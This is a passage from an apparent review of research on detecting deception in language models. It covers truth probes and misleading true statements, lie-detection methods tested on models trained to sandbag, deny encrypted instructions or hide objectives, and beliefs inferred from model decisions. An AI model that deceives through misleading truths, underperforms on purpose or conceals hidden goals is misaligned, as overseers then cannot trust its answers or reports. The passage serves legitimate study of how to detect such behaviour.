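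Berger first tested whether models can deceive without saying anything false. For each of 97 questions, a model had to do this by choosing from an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, fewer than expected from guessing.

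Berger then trained probes on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences and applied them to the three kinds of answer. One version used bare sentences. The other placed each sentence in a short dialogue, as the reply to a question. The probes flagged these shares of the answers as false:

| Model and training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
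| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare sentences | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With bare sentences, the probes missed about half of the misleading truths, a much higher share than they missed of the lies. Berger concludes that falsehood probes often miss deception that uses true statements, and that training on dialogues reduces this problem.

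A perfect probe of falsehood would flag none of the misleading truths, because they are true, so it is surprising how many these probes flagged. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may instead have learned whether a reply fits its question, since a remark about predators is an odd answer to a question about a hippopotamus. The Mistral results favour this simpler explanation, because Mistral's dialogue probe classified only 61% of ordinary test sentences correctly and flagged misleading truths more often than lies. Differences in wording may also have contributed, because Berger wrote all the misleading answers by hand, while many of the others came from the original dataset.

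In this second experiment, the models only processed answers that Berger supplied, without any instruction to mislead, so the probes could not have detected an intention to deceive. The label "deceptive" describes the effect the text would have on a listener.

One version of Smith and colleagues' proposal may still work on an answer like Bronston's, because they also suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the replies for known falsehoods. An examiner who asks, "Did you personally have an account?" forces a choice between the truth and a lie. But the examiner first has to notice the gap in the original answer, which is hard when the model knows more about the subject.

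Berger's own proposal is to probe for what the model expects its listener to believe and compare that with what the model itself takes to be true. In the SmartVault example, a probe meant to find truth might instead find a representation of human belief. Berger's method would probe for both, so it would work only if researchers could tell them apart.

### Asking the model about its own statements

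Wang and colleagues define a lie more broadly, as any statement that the model generally believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the falsehoods that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone. They compared methods in five settings, and allowed no training examples from the settings themselves:

| What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
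|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose | It answers correctly when the same question is neutral |
| Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Follows an encrypted instruction and denies that there is one | It carries out the instruction |
| Pursues a hidden objective and denies having one | Some unusual prompts make it reveal the objective |
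| Lies in a role set by a MASK prompt | It states the fact correctly without the pressure |

The simplest method quoted the conversation back to the model and asked whether the assistant had said anything factually inaccurate. Its average AUROC was 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on honest replies to prompts that encourage dishonesty, then questioning it with a prompt that calls for complete honesty, raised the average to 0.88, which no other method exceeded.

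Truth probing did worse, but there is no average to compare with 0.82. Wang and colleagues tried it on MASK lies and on the model with the hidden objective, then abandoned it after poor results. Probes trained on other lies generalised badly to the hidden objective. The researchers warn that dedicated work might have improved the techniques that failed, and mention that probes have been useful for other purposes in audits of frontier models.

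Their definition also puts probes at a disadvantage, because it counts a statement as a lie even if the model was momentarily confused and its computation did not represent the statement as false. A probe that reads the original computation can't detect such a lie, whereas a direct question makes the model evaluate the statement again. In the first setting, however, the activations clearly contained enough information, because a single feature of Claude Haiku 3.5 that represents a correct multiple-choice answer identified every lie. The labels in that setting recorded only whether an answer was correct, so this feature was almost ideal for the task. But researchers who did not know the format of the lies would have had no reason to pick it.

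The labels are less certain in the other settings. Without the password, the second model normally gets the maths wrong, so it may believe its wrong answers. When the researchers let it continue the conversation, it reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. The difference is some evidence of hidden knowledge, but the model also tends to report errors regardless of whether it made any.

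Asking the model works only if the model doesn't defend its lies when asked about them in another context. Three of the five models had learned to lie or to conceal something, but not to maintain the lie when they acted as judges. Wang and colleagues made no serious attempt to build models that lie consistently, although a working probe would be most useful for such models.

### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

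Researchers could also check a probe against the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's answers. Call it *z*, for example the model's belief that a patient has kidney disease. They assume that the chance of a particular decision, such as recommending a test, depends on *z* as follows:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β · ln[z/(1 − z)]

Here *P* is the probability that the model recommends the test, and α and β are constants fitted for each question. With α = 4.4 and β = 2, the model would recommend the test half the time at *z* = 0.1 and about 94% of the time at *z* = 0.3. β is always positive, so a stronger belief never makes the recommendation less likely. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could fit any behaviour, which would make *z* meaningless.

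For the most capable models, formulas fitted to two subjects also predicted decisions in a third. The subjects were kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. In the best models, the answer to one request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a researcher could get a reasonable estimate of *z* from that answer alone.

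This would allow a test that truth labels can't provide. Suppose a patient has kidney disease but the model's answers imply z = 0.1. A probe of belief should give "this patient has kidney disease" a low score, while a probe of truth should give it a high one. If the scores followed *z* across many cases in which the model was wrong, the probe would be tracking something closer to the model's view than to the facts. The probe score and *z* would have to come from the same run, or at least share the same reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the models' reported probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

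Agreement between *z* and the probe would not rule out the human simulator. A model might base all its decisions on what a typical doctor would conclude, and both *z* and the probe would then match the doctor's conclusions. Some philosophers would reply that a view that consistently guides a system's choices is its belief. Smolin and Wilder don't take a side or claim that belief requires any particular pattern in the activations.

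Deception is harder to handle because a model that wanted to hide a patient's illness could give all its answers as if the patient were healthy, and *z* would measure the pretence. A probe that agreed with *z* would then have missed the lie, while one that disagreed might have found the concealed belief or might just be wrong. The behavioural check is therefore most informative where the model has no reason to lie, and applying the probe where it does have a reason again relies on transfer. The "decisions" in these experiments are also only text, so they lack the conflict between words and actions that Smith and colleagues hope to find in agents.

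Shifting the activations along the probe's direction would be a stricter test. Smolin and Wilder's prompts include decisions that the model should take only if the probability exceeds 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. A shift that raised the model's belief from 8% to 15% should reverse the decision at 10% and leave the other three unchanged. A direction that just pushed the model towards "yes" would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The test requires a model that applies the stated thresholds, and the strongest model came closest to doing so. Gemma 3 4B, which is much more like the models in most probing studies, often changed its decision when the same threshold was presented as a bet.
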